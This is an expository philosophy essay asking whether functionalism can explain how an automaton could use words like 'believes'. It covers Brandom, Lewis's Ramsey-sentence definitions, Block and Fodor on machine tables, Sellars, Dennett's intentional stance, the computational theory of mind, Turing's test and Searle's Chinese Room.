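# Can Functionalism Show How an Automaton Could Use Intentional Vocabulary?

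## The question: belief words, functional roles and automata

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state stands in the right relations to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, so the definition does not require a brain. Philosophers developed the idea mainly in the last third of the twentieth century, often with the digital computer as their model. Many of them also argued that if a machine's states can play such roles, a machine could have beliefs.

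That conclusion concerns when people may truly say that a machine believes something. Whether the machine could itself say this of a person or another machine is a separate question. When a chess player remarks that the program wants the bishop off the long diagonal, the player is using the word "wants", not the program. A doll that plays a recording of "I think you're lovely" emits the word "think", but nobody supposes that the doll is using it. Many people would grant that a dog believes its ball is behind the sofa, though no dog can report what another dog believes. Using "believes" seems to take more than having beliefs, since reporting a belief involves making a claim, and making a claim ordinarily expresses a belief of one's own.

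### Why belief words resist physics

Intentional vocabulary is philosophers' term for the words we use to say what someone believes, wants, intends or means. Examples are "she believes that it is raining", "he wants the window shut", "they intend to leave before noon" and "by 'bank' I mean the side of the river". The name comes from an older technical term for the way a thought is directed at something, or is about it, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.

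Intentional words such as "believe" differ from the words of physics. A child can believe in a dragon that does not exist, whereas a stone can only rest on a table that does. Beliefs can also be false, but nothing in a list of masses, charges and positions counts as an error. Finally, replacing one name with another for the same person can make a true belief report false. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were one man, so if Twain weighed seventy kilograms, Clemens did too. Yet a reader can believe that Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Clemens did.

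Much of analytic philosophy has tried to close this gap. In *Extending the Project of Analysis* (2007), the American philosopher Robert Brandom describes naturalism as one such programme. Its supporters start from the vocabulary of fundamental physics, or of the natural sciences more broadly, and try to use logic to recover from it what people say about meaning, about what ought to be done and about what someone thinks. If they succeeded, "she believes that it is raining" would have an equivalent, however long, in terms a physicist already accepts.

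Brandom finds a less demanding form of naturalism in the work of the philosopher Huw Price. Price argues in effect that normative words, such as "ought" and "correct", do not reduce to the language of science, but that one might still describe in scientific language everything a person has to do to use them. The same might be true of "believes", since a description of what speakers do when they talk about beliefs need not be a translation of what they say. Someone could therefore give up on reducing "believes" to the language of physics and still think it possible to specify, and perhaps to build, a device that used the word properly.

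### Role and occupant

Brandom's book *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), which grew out of the same lectures, explains the functionalist idea by comparing "belief" and "desire" with "valve" and "pump". The flap of tissue between two chambers of the heart and the brass fitting under a sink are both valves because they control a flow, although they share no material or distinctive shape. We can therefore ask what role a valve plays separately from what fills that role, such as tissue or brass. Block's *What is Functionalism?* (1996) makes the same point with "carburetor", which applies to whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine, and "kidney", which biologists define partly by the filtering of blood.

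If "belief" is a word of this sort, we may not have to choose between dualism and the materialism that identifies each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Dualists held that minds are something over and above matter, and then had to explain how one moves the other. Materialists of this kind avoided that problem, but their view implied that a creature with a differently built brain could share none of our beliefs, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. The example of the valve suggests a position between the two. Every actual valve is wholly physical, as a materialist would insist, but a valve doesn't have to be made of any particular material, so we can't find out what valves have in common by listing what they are made of.

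The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes the view as officially neutral about materialism, because describing a mental state by its role leaves open whether a physical or non-physical state plays that role. Materialists have still liked the view, since most of them think it overwhelmingly likely that only physical states could play such roles. Block points out that functionalism is about what makes a pain a pain and does not settle what the beings who have pains are made of.

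The comparison with a valve is limited, because we can state a valve's job without mentioning other valves, whereas the job of a belief seems always to involve other mental states. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but leave it at home if she enjoys getting wet. Behaviourists tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to, and they failed because of cases like this. A functionalist needs a way to define several states together, by their relations to one another and to the outside world, and the theory of automata supplied a model for this.

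### A machine with two states

An automaton is a device whose present state and present input fix its next state and its output, according to a table. Each entry in the table has the same form: if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it produces that output and goes into that state. Block gives a very small example, a machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of "1"s. It has one kind of input, two outputs and two states, S1 and S2, and it starts in S1. Here is the whole of it:

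| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | emits "Odd", goes to S2 | emits "Even", goes to S1 |

When the machine receives a "1", it emits "Odd" and moves to S2. A second "1" makes it emit "Even" and move back, and a third produces "Odd" again. Because the same input produces different outputs, no rule that links inputs directly to outputs can describe the machine without mentioning its state. Brandom (2007), in *Elaborating Abilities*, takes this to be the difference between behaviourism and functionalism in miniature. A device with only one state always responds in the same way to the same kind of situation, while a device with several can also respond by changing state, which changes how it will respond next time.

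S1 is defined entirely by its role in the table, which mentions no lever position or voltage. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states related as follows: in the first, a "1" makes the device emit "Odd" and pass into the second; in the second, a "1" makes it emit "Even" and return to the first. The definition's only word for anything inside the machine is "state", and it introduces the two states together, each in terms of the other.

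Many things could satisfy the table. An engineer could build the detector from gears or transistors. Block notes that two people could do the work, each handling one box of the table, and that even an immaterial soul could do it if it were willing to follow the rules. For a functionalist, believing that it is raining is like being in S1, except that the table is vastly larger.

This freedom has limits, as an example from Block shows. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits, and shouts "one" again. We could label the bucket's physical condition at the first shout "S1" and the heat it then gives off "Odd", label its condition at the second shout "S2" and the heat "Even", and call the bucket a parity detector. But if nobody had made the first shout, a real parity detector would still have been in S1 when the later shout came, and would have answered "Odd". Labels attached to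 the bucket after the event support no such prediction. A state plays a role only if it would also have behaved as the table requires under inputs that never came. This requirement matters for machines because without it anything would have beliefs under some labelling.

### What the parrot lacks

The parity detector emits the English word "Odd" exactly when the count is odd, but one might hesitate to say that it thereby claims the count is odd. Another of Brandom's automata, the "laughing Santa" machine, makes the reason easier to see. It emits an "h", then an "a" or an "o", then either adds an exclamation mark and stops or goes back for another "h". It can write any string of this pattern, such as "hahoho!", or read strings and accept all and only those that fit. If a vocabulary is merely a set of strings, the machine has complete command of one, but none of the strings means anything to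 it.

In the rest of the discussion, a vocabulary is a set of expressions together with their meanings, and using one takes more than producing the right marks on the right occasions. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. A photocell wired to a loudspeaker could do as well, and both might be more reliable than a person with poor eyesight. But the parrot is only responding to a stimulus. It does not know that a red thing is coloured, or that it cannot be green all over. A human speaker who reports that the traffic light is red is ready to draw such conclusions, and to withdraw the report if someone shows that the light was green.

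Reliable sorting is too common to count as thought. A lump of iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom gives an example in which a person is no better placed than the iron. You are given a wand that lights up when pointed at something "grivey". You find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, while dogs and window shades are not. Soon you can apply the word without ever making a mistake, but you still have no idea what you are calling these things, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. Brandom follows Wilfrid Sellars, the mid-century American philosopher on whom he draws most, in holding that words describe objects, rather than just label them, only because they place those objects "in a space of implications". A sorter that learned its skill from experience would still only be labeling.

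The extreme cases are persuasive, but the cases in between are less clear. No speaker knows everything that follows from "red", and there is no obvious number of implications a child must grasp to be describing rather than just labelling. Brandom lets people call mere labels "concepts" if they want to be generous to animals and infants, as long as they don't also credit the labeller with what comes with real description. That seems right, but it leaves open how much inferential ability description requires, which will matter for machines that draw some inferences well and others badly.

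Brandom calls the capacity at issue sapience, the ability to use concepts and reasons, and distinguishes it from sentience, the ability to feel. The parrot is sentient and the photocell is not, but in his account of Sellars, Brandom treats that difference as irrelevant to knowledge, because both respond reliably to red things and both lack the sapience of a genuine observer. Whether a machine could feel anything is therefore a separate question from whether it could think or talk.

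### Talking and believing

Brandom defines an autonomous discursive practice as a way of using language that one could engage in without engaging in any other. By this standard, a list of implications for "red" is not yet a language, and most vocabularies fail too. Nobody could use names without using sentences. The vocabulary of physics is not a language in this sense, because physicists need a great deal of ordinary talk to use its terms. Reports of what one sees also fail, because they count as reports only because they can serve as premises, and drawing a conclusion from a premise is doing something other than reporting.

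For Brandom, the indispensable core of any linguistic practice is assertion, or making claims, together with inference, because a claim can both be a reason and need one. In a famous example of Wittgenstein's, a builder calls out "slab" or "block" and an assistant fetches the stone. Brandom denies that this is language. He thinks the calls are signals with a correct response, and not even orders, because an order describes what would count as obeying it, and only people who can also say that the door is shut can order someone to shut it. Wittgenstein himself doubted that language has any such core.

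AI-functionalism is, broadly, functionalism about thought and concept use, applied to the roles that states can play in automata. In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom states it more exactly as the claim that an algorithm could combine some set of abilities into an autonomous discursive practice, and that each of these abilities could belong to something that does not talk at all. An automaton with those abilities and the right table would be a speaker. Alan Turing likewise looked for talk when he proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation.

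Brandom defines a thesis about thinking in terms of talking because of what a belief is. To believe that it is raining is to take something to be so, and what one takes to be so can support further conclusions and can itself need support. Brandom (2018) holds that the primary vehicle for this kind of content is the declarative sentence, which we use to make claims. If so, we understand what it is to hold a belief by understanding what it is to make a claim, and a creature that could not make claims would have beliefs only in some thinner sense.

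Many philosophers would instead explain speech in terms of belief. Block reports Jerry Fodor's argument that we must suppose a language of thought, a system of structured symbols in the brain, to explain how people can have indefinitely many different thoughts. On a view like that, belief can come before speech, which merely expresses it. The disagreement matters a great deal for dogs and infants, but less for a machine that really did make assertions and give reasons for them, because such a machine would have beliefs on either account. Brandom's view rules out crediting an automaton with beliefs, in the full sense, merely because its inner states guide it successfully around the world.

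The words "believes that" are part of language. To report that a neighbour believes it is raining, a speaker must also be able to use the sentence "it is raining" as a claim with consequences. An automaton that spoke of beliefs would therefore have to be able to talk about something else, such as the weather, and do whatever else is needed to say who thinks what about it.

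## Defining belief by the role it plays

A functionalist who wants to define belief has to say what its role is. We could read the roles of the parity detector's two states off its table, but nobody has such a table for a person. People do know a lot about beliefs from everyday life, including how people come by them and what they then tend to do. The American philosopher David Lewis worked out how to turn this knowledge into a definition, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's.

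### From a theory to a definition

Suppose that two sentences contain everything we know about belief and desire:

1. Anyone who sees rain comes to believe that it is raining.
2. Anyone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella when going out.

The definition should contain no mental words, so we first remove them from the theory's inputs and outputs. "Sees" is a mental word, so we can replace "sees rain" with "has rain falling in front of her open eyes". We can keep "takes an umbrella" if it refers only to a bodily movement. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block quotes the philosopher David Armstrong to explain why. If "behaviour" already meant the behaviour of something with a mind, an account of the mind in terms of behaviour would be circular.

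Two mental terms remain, "believes that it is raining" and "wants to stay dry". We put the variables B and D in their place, and then write "there is a state such that" in front for each variable. Philosophers call the result the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

> There are states B and D such that having rain fall in front of one's open eyes puts one in B, and anyone in both B and D takes an umbrella when going out.

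The definition follows directly. A person believes that it is raining if and only if there are states B and D related in this way and she is in B. She wants to stay dry if and only if there are two such states and she is in D. In symbols, where T(B, D) is the theory with its mental terms replaced:

> x believes that it is raining ↔ ∃B ∃D [T(B, D) & x is in B]

Desire enters the definition of belief only as "some state", so there is no circle.

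Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to explain why describing the role something plays counts as defining it. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names and the detective doesn't explain them, but by the end everyone understands that they stand for the three people who did these things. If the guests then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did them, it follows that X is Plum. Lewis thinks the same will happen with minds. If a belief is by definition whatever occupies a certain role, and physiologists find that a neural state occupies it, then the belief is that neural state.

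Something else could occupy the role in a machine, and Lewis allows for different occupants in different organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that other functionalists identify a mental state with the property of having something that occupies the role, so creatures with different internal makeups can share the same state. The choice makes little difference to whether a machine believes anything, because on both versions it does if something in it occupies the role.

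Two sentences are too few to define belief and desire, because an umbrella stand with a camera, a mechanical arm and two switches could satisfy them. The camera turns on the first switch when it detects rain, and the owner turns on the second when wearing a good suit. If both are on when the front door opens, the arm lifts out an umbrella. If we count the camera as eyes, the theory implies that the stand believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Block makes the same point about a toy definition of pain, which would fit a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch". The umbrella theory also doesn't distinguish wanting to stay dry from wanting to protect one's hat, since either desire could play the role of D.

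Lewis's remedy is a much bigger theory. It would include every platitude about how mental states relate to stimuli, behaviour and one another, as long as everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Most of the platitudes would describe only what people tend to do, since people who believe it is raining sometimes forget their umbrellas. A few platitudes may be wrong, so a set of states needs to satisfy only most of them. The umbrella stand would fail badly, because it never looks for an umbrella that someone has moved and would not doubt its camera if told that a neighbour was hosing the windows.

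### Why one machine state is not one belief

In *The nature of mental states* (1967, reprinted in 1975), Hilary Putnam had already proposed that an organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton. The automaton's table gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every state and every complete set of sensory inputs. Pain would then be a functional state of the whole organism. Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis, whereas Lewis gave an account of what mental words mean. Putnam thought it more likely than the hypothesis that pain is a brain state, because octopuses feel pain too and their brains are very different from ours.

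The simplest way to extend the idea to all mental states is to pair each one with a single state in the table, but this fails because an automaton is in exactly one of those states at any time. Believing that it will rain would be a state that leads the automaton to take an umbrella if it also wants to stay dry. Wanting to stay dry would be a different state, so the automaton could never have the belief and the desire together, and the belief could never lead it to take an umbrella.

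Block and Fodor (1972) raised this difficulty, along with several others, in *What Psychological States are Not*. We could avoid it in the umbrella case by using four table states: S1 for neither attitude, S2 for the belief alone, S3 for the desire alone and S4 for both. Believing that it is raining then means being in either S2 or S4, so the belief is no longer a single state of the table. The number of states also grows quickly. Twenty beliefs and desires that can occur in any combination require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, table states, and each belief corresponds to half of them.

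A table lists finitely many states, but there seems to be no limit to what a person could believe. Block and Fodor give the example of the series 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and so on. Only limited memory and mortality prevent a person from believing every equation in the series. A table also leaves out how beliefs are related. Believing that it is raining is somehow part of believing that it is raining and windy, but no state in a table is part of another.

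None of this shows that a believer can't be an automaton. Block and Fodor distinguish the states listed in the table from what they call computational states, which are any states describable in terms of the machine's inputs, outputs and table states. Examples include having just run through 372 table states and being in either S2 or S4. Beliefs might correspond to computational states, though working out which ones takes much more theory.

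The Ramsey–Lewis method allows simultaneous states, because a person can be in B and D together. To cover the unlimited number of possible beliefs, Lewis suggests treating belief as one relation between people and propositions, just as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers. The platitudes then become general. For any outcome q and action A, someone who wants q and believes that A will bring it about tends to do A.

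### What makes it a belief about rain

A general platitude of this sort helps to distinguish beliefs from desires and guesses. Beliefs come from perception and inference, and they guide us towards what we want. But since the platitude applies to every proposition alike, it can't distinguish the belief that it is raining from the belief that it is snowing. We still need a way to get from a state of a brain or a circuit to a proposition, as we can already get from a warm object to a number of degrees.

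According to one proposal, conceptual role semantics, a state is the belief that it is raining if its causal relations to other states mirror the relations between the proposition that it is raining and other propositions. For example, that proposition implies that water is falling, is evidence that the streets are wet, and gives a reason to bring in the washing.

Wilfrid Sellars gives an account of this kind for language in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). He argues that to say what an utterance means is to classify it by its function, much as we classify a piece of wood as a pawn by what it does in chess. On this account, someone who explains that "Es regnet" means that it is raining is using a familiar English sentence as a sample to convey that the German one does the same job, rather than connecting the German words to some further thing, their meaning.

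Sellars finds three kinds of move in any language. Language entry transitions lead from perception to words, as when someone faced with a red thing says "This is red". Intra-linguistic moves lead from words to words, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". Language departure transitions lead from words to action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and the hand goes up. The sentence "It is raining" therefore means what it does because people say it when they see rain, infer "The washing will get wet", and then say "I will bring in the washing" and go outside.

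Sellars cares even more about the combinations that speakers avoid than the ones they produce. Suppose Tom utters "It is not raining", but is also disposed to say in all seriousness, when the weather matters a great deal, "It is raining and it is not raining". Sellars thinks it would be absurd to report that Tom had said it was not raining, since he had only made the noises. The example also applies to thought because Sellars uses a deliberately simplified picture in which thinking that it is raining is just saying so spontaneously, or being about to say so.

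A machine with sensors, motors and a program for getting from one sentence to another could apparently make moves of all three kinds, which is why this account appeals to AI-functionalists. But the account may be incomplete. In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves are and offers no basis for evaluating them. Gauker also thinks that by modelling thought on speech addressed to nobody, Sellars neglected how people use language to cooperate. The first objection is more serious for machines. A program can produce one sentence after another without inferring anything. If causal patterns can't make one step correct and another mistaken, as some critics argue, we can't tell from a list of transitions which sequences are inferences.

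The main rival approach starts from links between the mind and the world. In the 1980s, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed informational theories of content. On these theories, a state is about rain because of its causal or lawlike connection to rain, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature. The theories appeal partly because inferences alone seem to connect sentences only with other sentences. In Putnam's thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. An Earthling and her twin there could reason in exactly the same way, yet many philosophers judge that only the Earthling has beliefs about water. Tyler Burge argued that what people believe also depends on their speech community. If a man says he has arthritis in his thigh, what he believes depends partly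 on whether doctors and others around him use "arthritis" only for joints.

Informational theories have difficulty explaining mistakes. If a garden sprinkler on the window puts me in the state that rain usually puts me in, we want to say that I falsely believe it is raining. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it is about rain or sprinklers, and my belief is true. Dretske once suggested counting only the causes that operated while the person was learning the concept. Fodor proposed that sprinklers trigger the state only because rain does, while rain would still trigger it if sprinklers did not. Even if one of these replies explains mistakes, it does not explain sapience, which Brandom's parrot lacks despite its reliable connection to red things. Fodor would have rejected Brandom's demand for inference, since he held that a creature could have a concept without being able to draw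 any particular inferences with it.

The two approaches are easier to combine than they appear in the debate. Sellars's entry transitions already connect words to things, and Block calls functional theories "long-arm" when their inputs and outputs include objects in the environment. The umbrella theory was long-arm because its input was rain rather than activity in the retina. A "short-arm" theory that describes inputs as activity in human sense organs excludes anything without human nerves, so anyone who wants to leave open whether machines can have beliefs has a reason to prefer a long-arm theory.

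### Different theories, different beliefs?

A meteorologist and a five-year-old look out of the window and both say that it is raining. The meteorologist connects rain with pressure fronts and condensation, and the child connects it with puddles and having to stay indoors. If the role of a belief includes all its connections, they don't share this belief, and perhaps they share no beliefs at all.

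The problem is worst for machine states. Block and Fodor imagine two people who are alike except that, on stubbing a toe, one is most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn". Their machine tables give different outputs at that point, so the two people are not in the same state when they stub their toes. Any state that leads to that one must also differ, and so must any state that leads to those. If every state in a table eventually leads to every other, two automata that differ anywhere have no states in common.

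Lewis can avoid this result because he doesn't require a perfect fit. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but we still know who the murderers are. "X", "Y" and "Z" name whoever comes closest to fitting the story, as long as they come close enough and nobody else comes equally close. Similarly, a person who says "darn" comes close enough to fitting our common theory of pain. Lewis's theory contains only what everyone knows about the mind, so it leaves out private opinions about the weather.

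This reply works better for belief in general than for belief about rain. People share the platitudes about what beliefs do, but it is hard to say what makes a belief a belief about rain without bringing in the speaker's other opinions about rain. Translators face the same difficulty. Gauker points out that the German word "Gewohnheit" sometimes means a habit and sometimes a custom, and that we can choose between them only by judging how close the case is to familiar examples. Functional classification probably has to work the same way, which would make sharing a belief a matter of degree. That seems tolerable, since we easily understand how the meteorologist and the child agree about the weather while differing over what rain is.

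Someone still has to decide how close is close enough, or which part of the role is essential. Many philosophers doubt that there is a principled line between a word's meaning and further information about the thing it refers to. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that this makes definitions drawn from theories imprecise, but argues that the imprecision is normally harmless because it doesn't affect what the terms refer to. For example, people who disagree about which sentences in the detective's story are essential can still agree that X is Plum.

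Defining belief by common-sense platitudes about its role works well for human beings, who satisfy nearly all the platitudes however we select them. It works less well for a machine that satisfies only some. If the machine draws sound conclusions from "It is raining" but never acts on them, then whether it believes anything may depend on which platitudes we treat as essential, and people have had little reason to decide which ones are.

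### The same behaviour from different insides

A machine might also behave exactly as we do while working quite differently inside. In Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), humans meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from their own. The two peoples trade, read each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Psychologists then discover that the mechanisms underlying their behaviour are very different. It would be odd to conclude that the Martians had never believed anything, so a functionalist shouldn't require a believer's psychology to match ours in detail.

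A more extreme case makes it harder to dismiss internal processing as irrelevant. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the current signals from the body's senses in the first column of the open sheet, sends the body the instruction in the second column, and then opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Someone has filled in the sheets so that the body behaves, and would behave, exactly as it would have with its original brain. Pelczar argues that what a system thinks depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, in which case the spreadsheets preserve all the person's beliefs. On the view he calls mainstream functionalism, the processing between input and output matters too, and this system may have no mind.

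The spreadsheets are a machine table, with each sheet as a state. They also pass the test that the bucket of water failed, because they fix what would happen under inputs that never come. It is less clear whether they pass Lewis's test. He defines a mental state as a state "of whatever sort" with the right causes and effects. Here, the belief that it is raining could only be the condition of having open one of the vast number of sheets on which the body would act as if it were raining. The system has the belief if that condition counts as a state, but not if a belief has to be a single thing that causes movements on many different occasions, because a separate entry produces each movement.

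In practice, nobody will have to decide about a machine like this. With only ten possible inputs at each of a hundred moments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that behaved well across such a range would have to reuse the same inner resources. Good behaviour in many varied situations is therefore evidence of some inner organisation, though not necessarily one like ours.

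### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought philosophers asked too much of belief words when they looked for inner states to match them. From the early 1970s he described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, from what its designers meant it to do, or from what a rational agent ought to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He called the third the intentional stance. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, or even from its program, but a decent player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in rich detail.

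This view differs from Lewis's on what would make a belief report false. If nothing inside people came close to filling the roles of belief and desire, Lewis would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Dennett requires only that the pattern in people's behaviour be real, and he did not expect to find a separate inner state for each belief. The spreadsheet brain would therefore have beliefs by his test. Pelczar remarks that theories that assign mental states by interpreting behaviour in light of norms are as liberal as behaviourism about what can represent the world.

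Dennett's test does not require speech either. A dog passes it easily, and a chess computer passes it within the limits of the game, although Brandom would credit them with beliefs only in a thinner sense. A human player who explains the computer's blunder by saying "it thinks the bishop is safe" needs the further ability to keep track of both whether the bishop is safe and whether the computer takes it to be safe.

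## The claim that thinking is manipulating symbols

Dennett can leave open what goes on inside a chess computer, because he asks only whether the intentional stance predicts what the computer does. Many early researchers in artificial intelligence went further and held that thinking is a kind of computation, in which a thinker turns symbols into other symbols according to rules. Philosophers call this the computational theory of mind, and it supplied the standard argument for AI-functionalism.

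The idea is much older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "reasoning is but reckoning". Three centuries later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had programmed a computer to prove theorems in logic, turned the idea into an empirical hypothesis. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that Newell and Simon proposed that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Only the sufficiency claim matters for machines, because if it is true, a machine could think by computing even though people might think in some other way. Rapaport accordingly argues in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that computationalists should claim only that cognition is computable, not that human cognition is computation.

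The classical argument runs as follows:

1. Thinking is manipulating meaningful symbols according to rules.
2. A physical device can manipulate symbols as their meanings require, if the shapes of the symbols encode those meanings.
3. So a physical device that runs the right program thinks.

The second premise answers an old difficulty. What follows from "it is raining" depends on what the sentence means, but nothing physical moves because of what a word means. It used to seem that something in the head must read our thoughts and apply the rules of reason to them. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, points out that such a reader would have to be a complete little person, whose own thinking we would then have to explain.

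### Equations and figures

Descartes had already found a case in which shapes encode meanings. If we give every point on a plane a pair of numbers, lines and curves become equations. A circle of radius 5 around the origin is x² + y² = 25, and a certain sloping line is y = x + 1. To find where they cross, we could draw them. We could also put x + 1 in place of y and follow the rules of algebra:

> x² + (x + 1)² = 25
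> 2x² + 2x − 24 = 0
> (x − 3)(x + 4) = 0

So x is 3 or −4, and the line crosses the circle at (3, 4) and (−4, −3). If we raise the line to y = x + 10, the equation has no real solution, so the line misses the circle. A clerk who had never seen a circle could work this out by moving letters and numerals around. Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, says the formulas matched the figures so thoroughly that manipulating the formulas could seem a way of understanding the figures.

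Haugeland explains why the method works by comparing algebra to a game. A formal system, in his sense, has tokens, a starting position and rules for moving. Nothing else about the tokens matters, so one could play peg solitaire with helicopters on a big enough board. In algebra the tokens are equations, and a move is writing down a new one. If the starting equations are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, a player who follows the rules will write down only truths, even if she doesn't know what any of the equations mean. Haugeland's slogan is that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax here means the tokens and the rules for them, and semantics means what the tokens stand for. A computer is a device that plays such a game automatically.

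We can't read whatever meanings we like into the tokens. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷", which is gibberish as ordinary arithmetic. But if "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, the string reads 1 + 1 = 2. Extended to the other signs, the same code turns "84−1×5=" into 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. There are over a trillion ways to shuffle the usual meanings among the machine's fifteen signs, and most of them yield nonsense. Codes that make the outputs true are therefore rare, and finding one lets us predict what the machine will print next.

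The slogan is much harder to defend outside mathematics. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, the false answer "Chicago" makes more sense than the true statement that 2 + 7 = 9. A good answer also has to be relevant, worth giving and consistent with what the speaker said before. Logicians can prove that certain rules preserve truth, but Haugeland knew of no comparable rules for preserving good sense. He counted this lack among the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

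### Simulated fires and simulated thoughts

Engineers use symbols to simulate traffic, weather and forest fires. The symbols change as the cars, clouds or trees do, but nobody mistakes the symbols for the things they represent. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) remarks that a simulated five-alarm fire won't burn down the neighbourhood and a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched, and he asks why anybody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

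Defenders of the computational theory think that reasoning is like chess, in that a good enough simulation of it is the real thing. If a computer reproduces a game between two chess masters move by move, the result is a game of chess, because a game consists of moves that follow the rules, whatever the pieces are made of. A simulated fire, however, is not a fire, because a fire has to burn something.

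But saying so repeats the first premise. If thinking is manipulating symbols by rule, a program that carries out the same manipulations is thinking. If thinking is some other process, which the symbols only describe, the program isn't thinking, just as the simulated storm isn't wet. The success of a simulation can't settle which is true. Brandom concludes that the only reason to treat thought differently from fire is whatever reason we have to believe the computational theory, which he regards as controversial and as carrying a heavy burden of proof.

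### Turing's test

One can also ask whether a machine thinks without a theory of how thinking works. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a digital computer in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he found too unclear to answer.

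Typing hides the machine's body and voice, and Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator sets a chess problem and asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for thirty seconds and answers 105621. That answer is 100 too low, the sort of mistake that would help a machine pass for a person.

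A machine might think quite differently from a human and so do badly on Turing's test. Turing thought this a strong objection, but replied that we need not worry about it if some machine does well. The test is therefore useful mainly when a machine passes, since a machine could fail it and still think.

Brandom accepts the Turing test. He sees no point in denying that something is really talking if nobody can tell it from other speakers, however long and wide-ranging the conversation. Since he explains thought in terms of talk, he also counts such a thing as thinking. But he considers this far from enough to establish the computational theory, because passing the test doesn't show whether something talks by manipulating symbols inside.

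### The man in the room

Searle rejects both the test and the theory. Turing had explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who must follow a book of rules. Searle imagines doing the clerk's job himself.

His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger. People can infer that he didn't, and the program could also give that answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

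Searle, who knows no Chinese, supposes that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and they identify the characters only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the characters he hands out answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has everything the computer has (the inputs, the outputs and the program), Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as an attack on functionalism in general and on the computational theory in particular.

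According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the paper and the stores of characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers.

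This answer is less decisive than it looks. Haugeland describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that has the same structure as peg solitaire. Someone who memorised its rules could solve the solitaire puzzle without realising it. So a process that a person carries out in his head can have features he is unaware of, and according to the systems reply, understanding Chinese is one of them. Searle objects that this begs the question, since the only evidence for a second understander in the man's head is that the right answers come out, and he meant the example to show that right answers aren't enough for understanding. But the man's failure to notice any understanding is decisive only if the understanding would have to be his. Brandom describes the thought experiment as a reminder that functionalism, which looks at thinkers from outside, fits badly with what we know of understanding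 from our own case.

Supporters of the robot reply put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle responds that this concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. Functionalists who already include rain and umbrellas in the role of a belief can readily accept this, though they must then give up the claim that the right program is enough on its own. Searle adds that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera and some that he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know either fact. Here he again relies on what the man knows, so anyone convinced by the systems reply will give it again.

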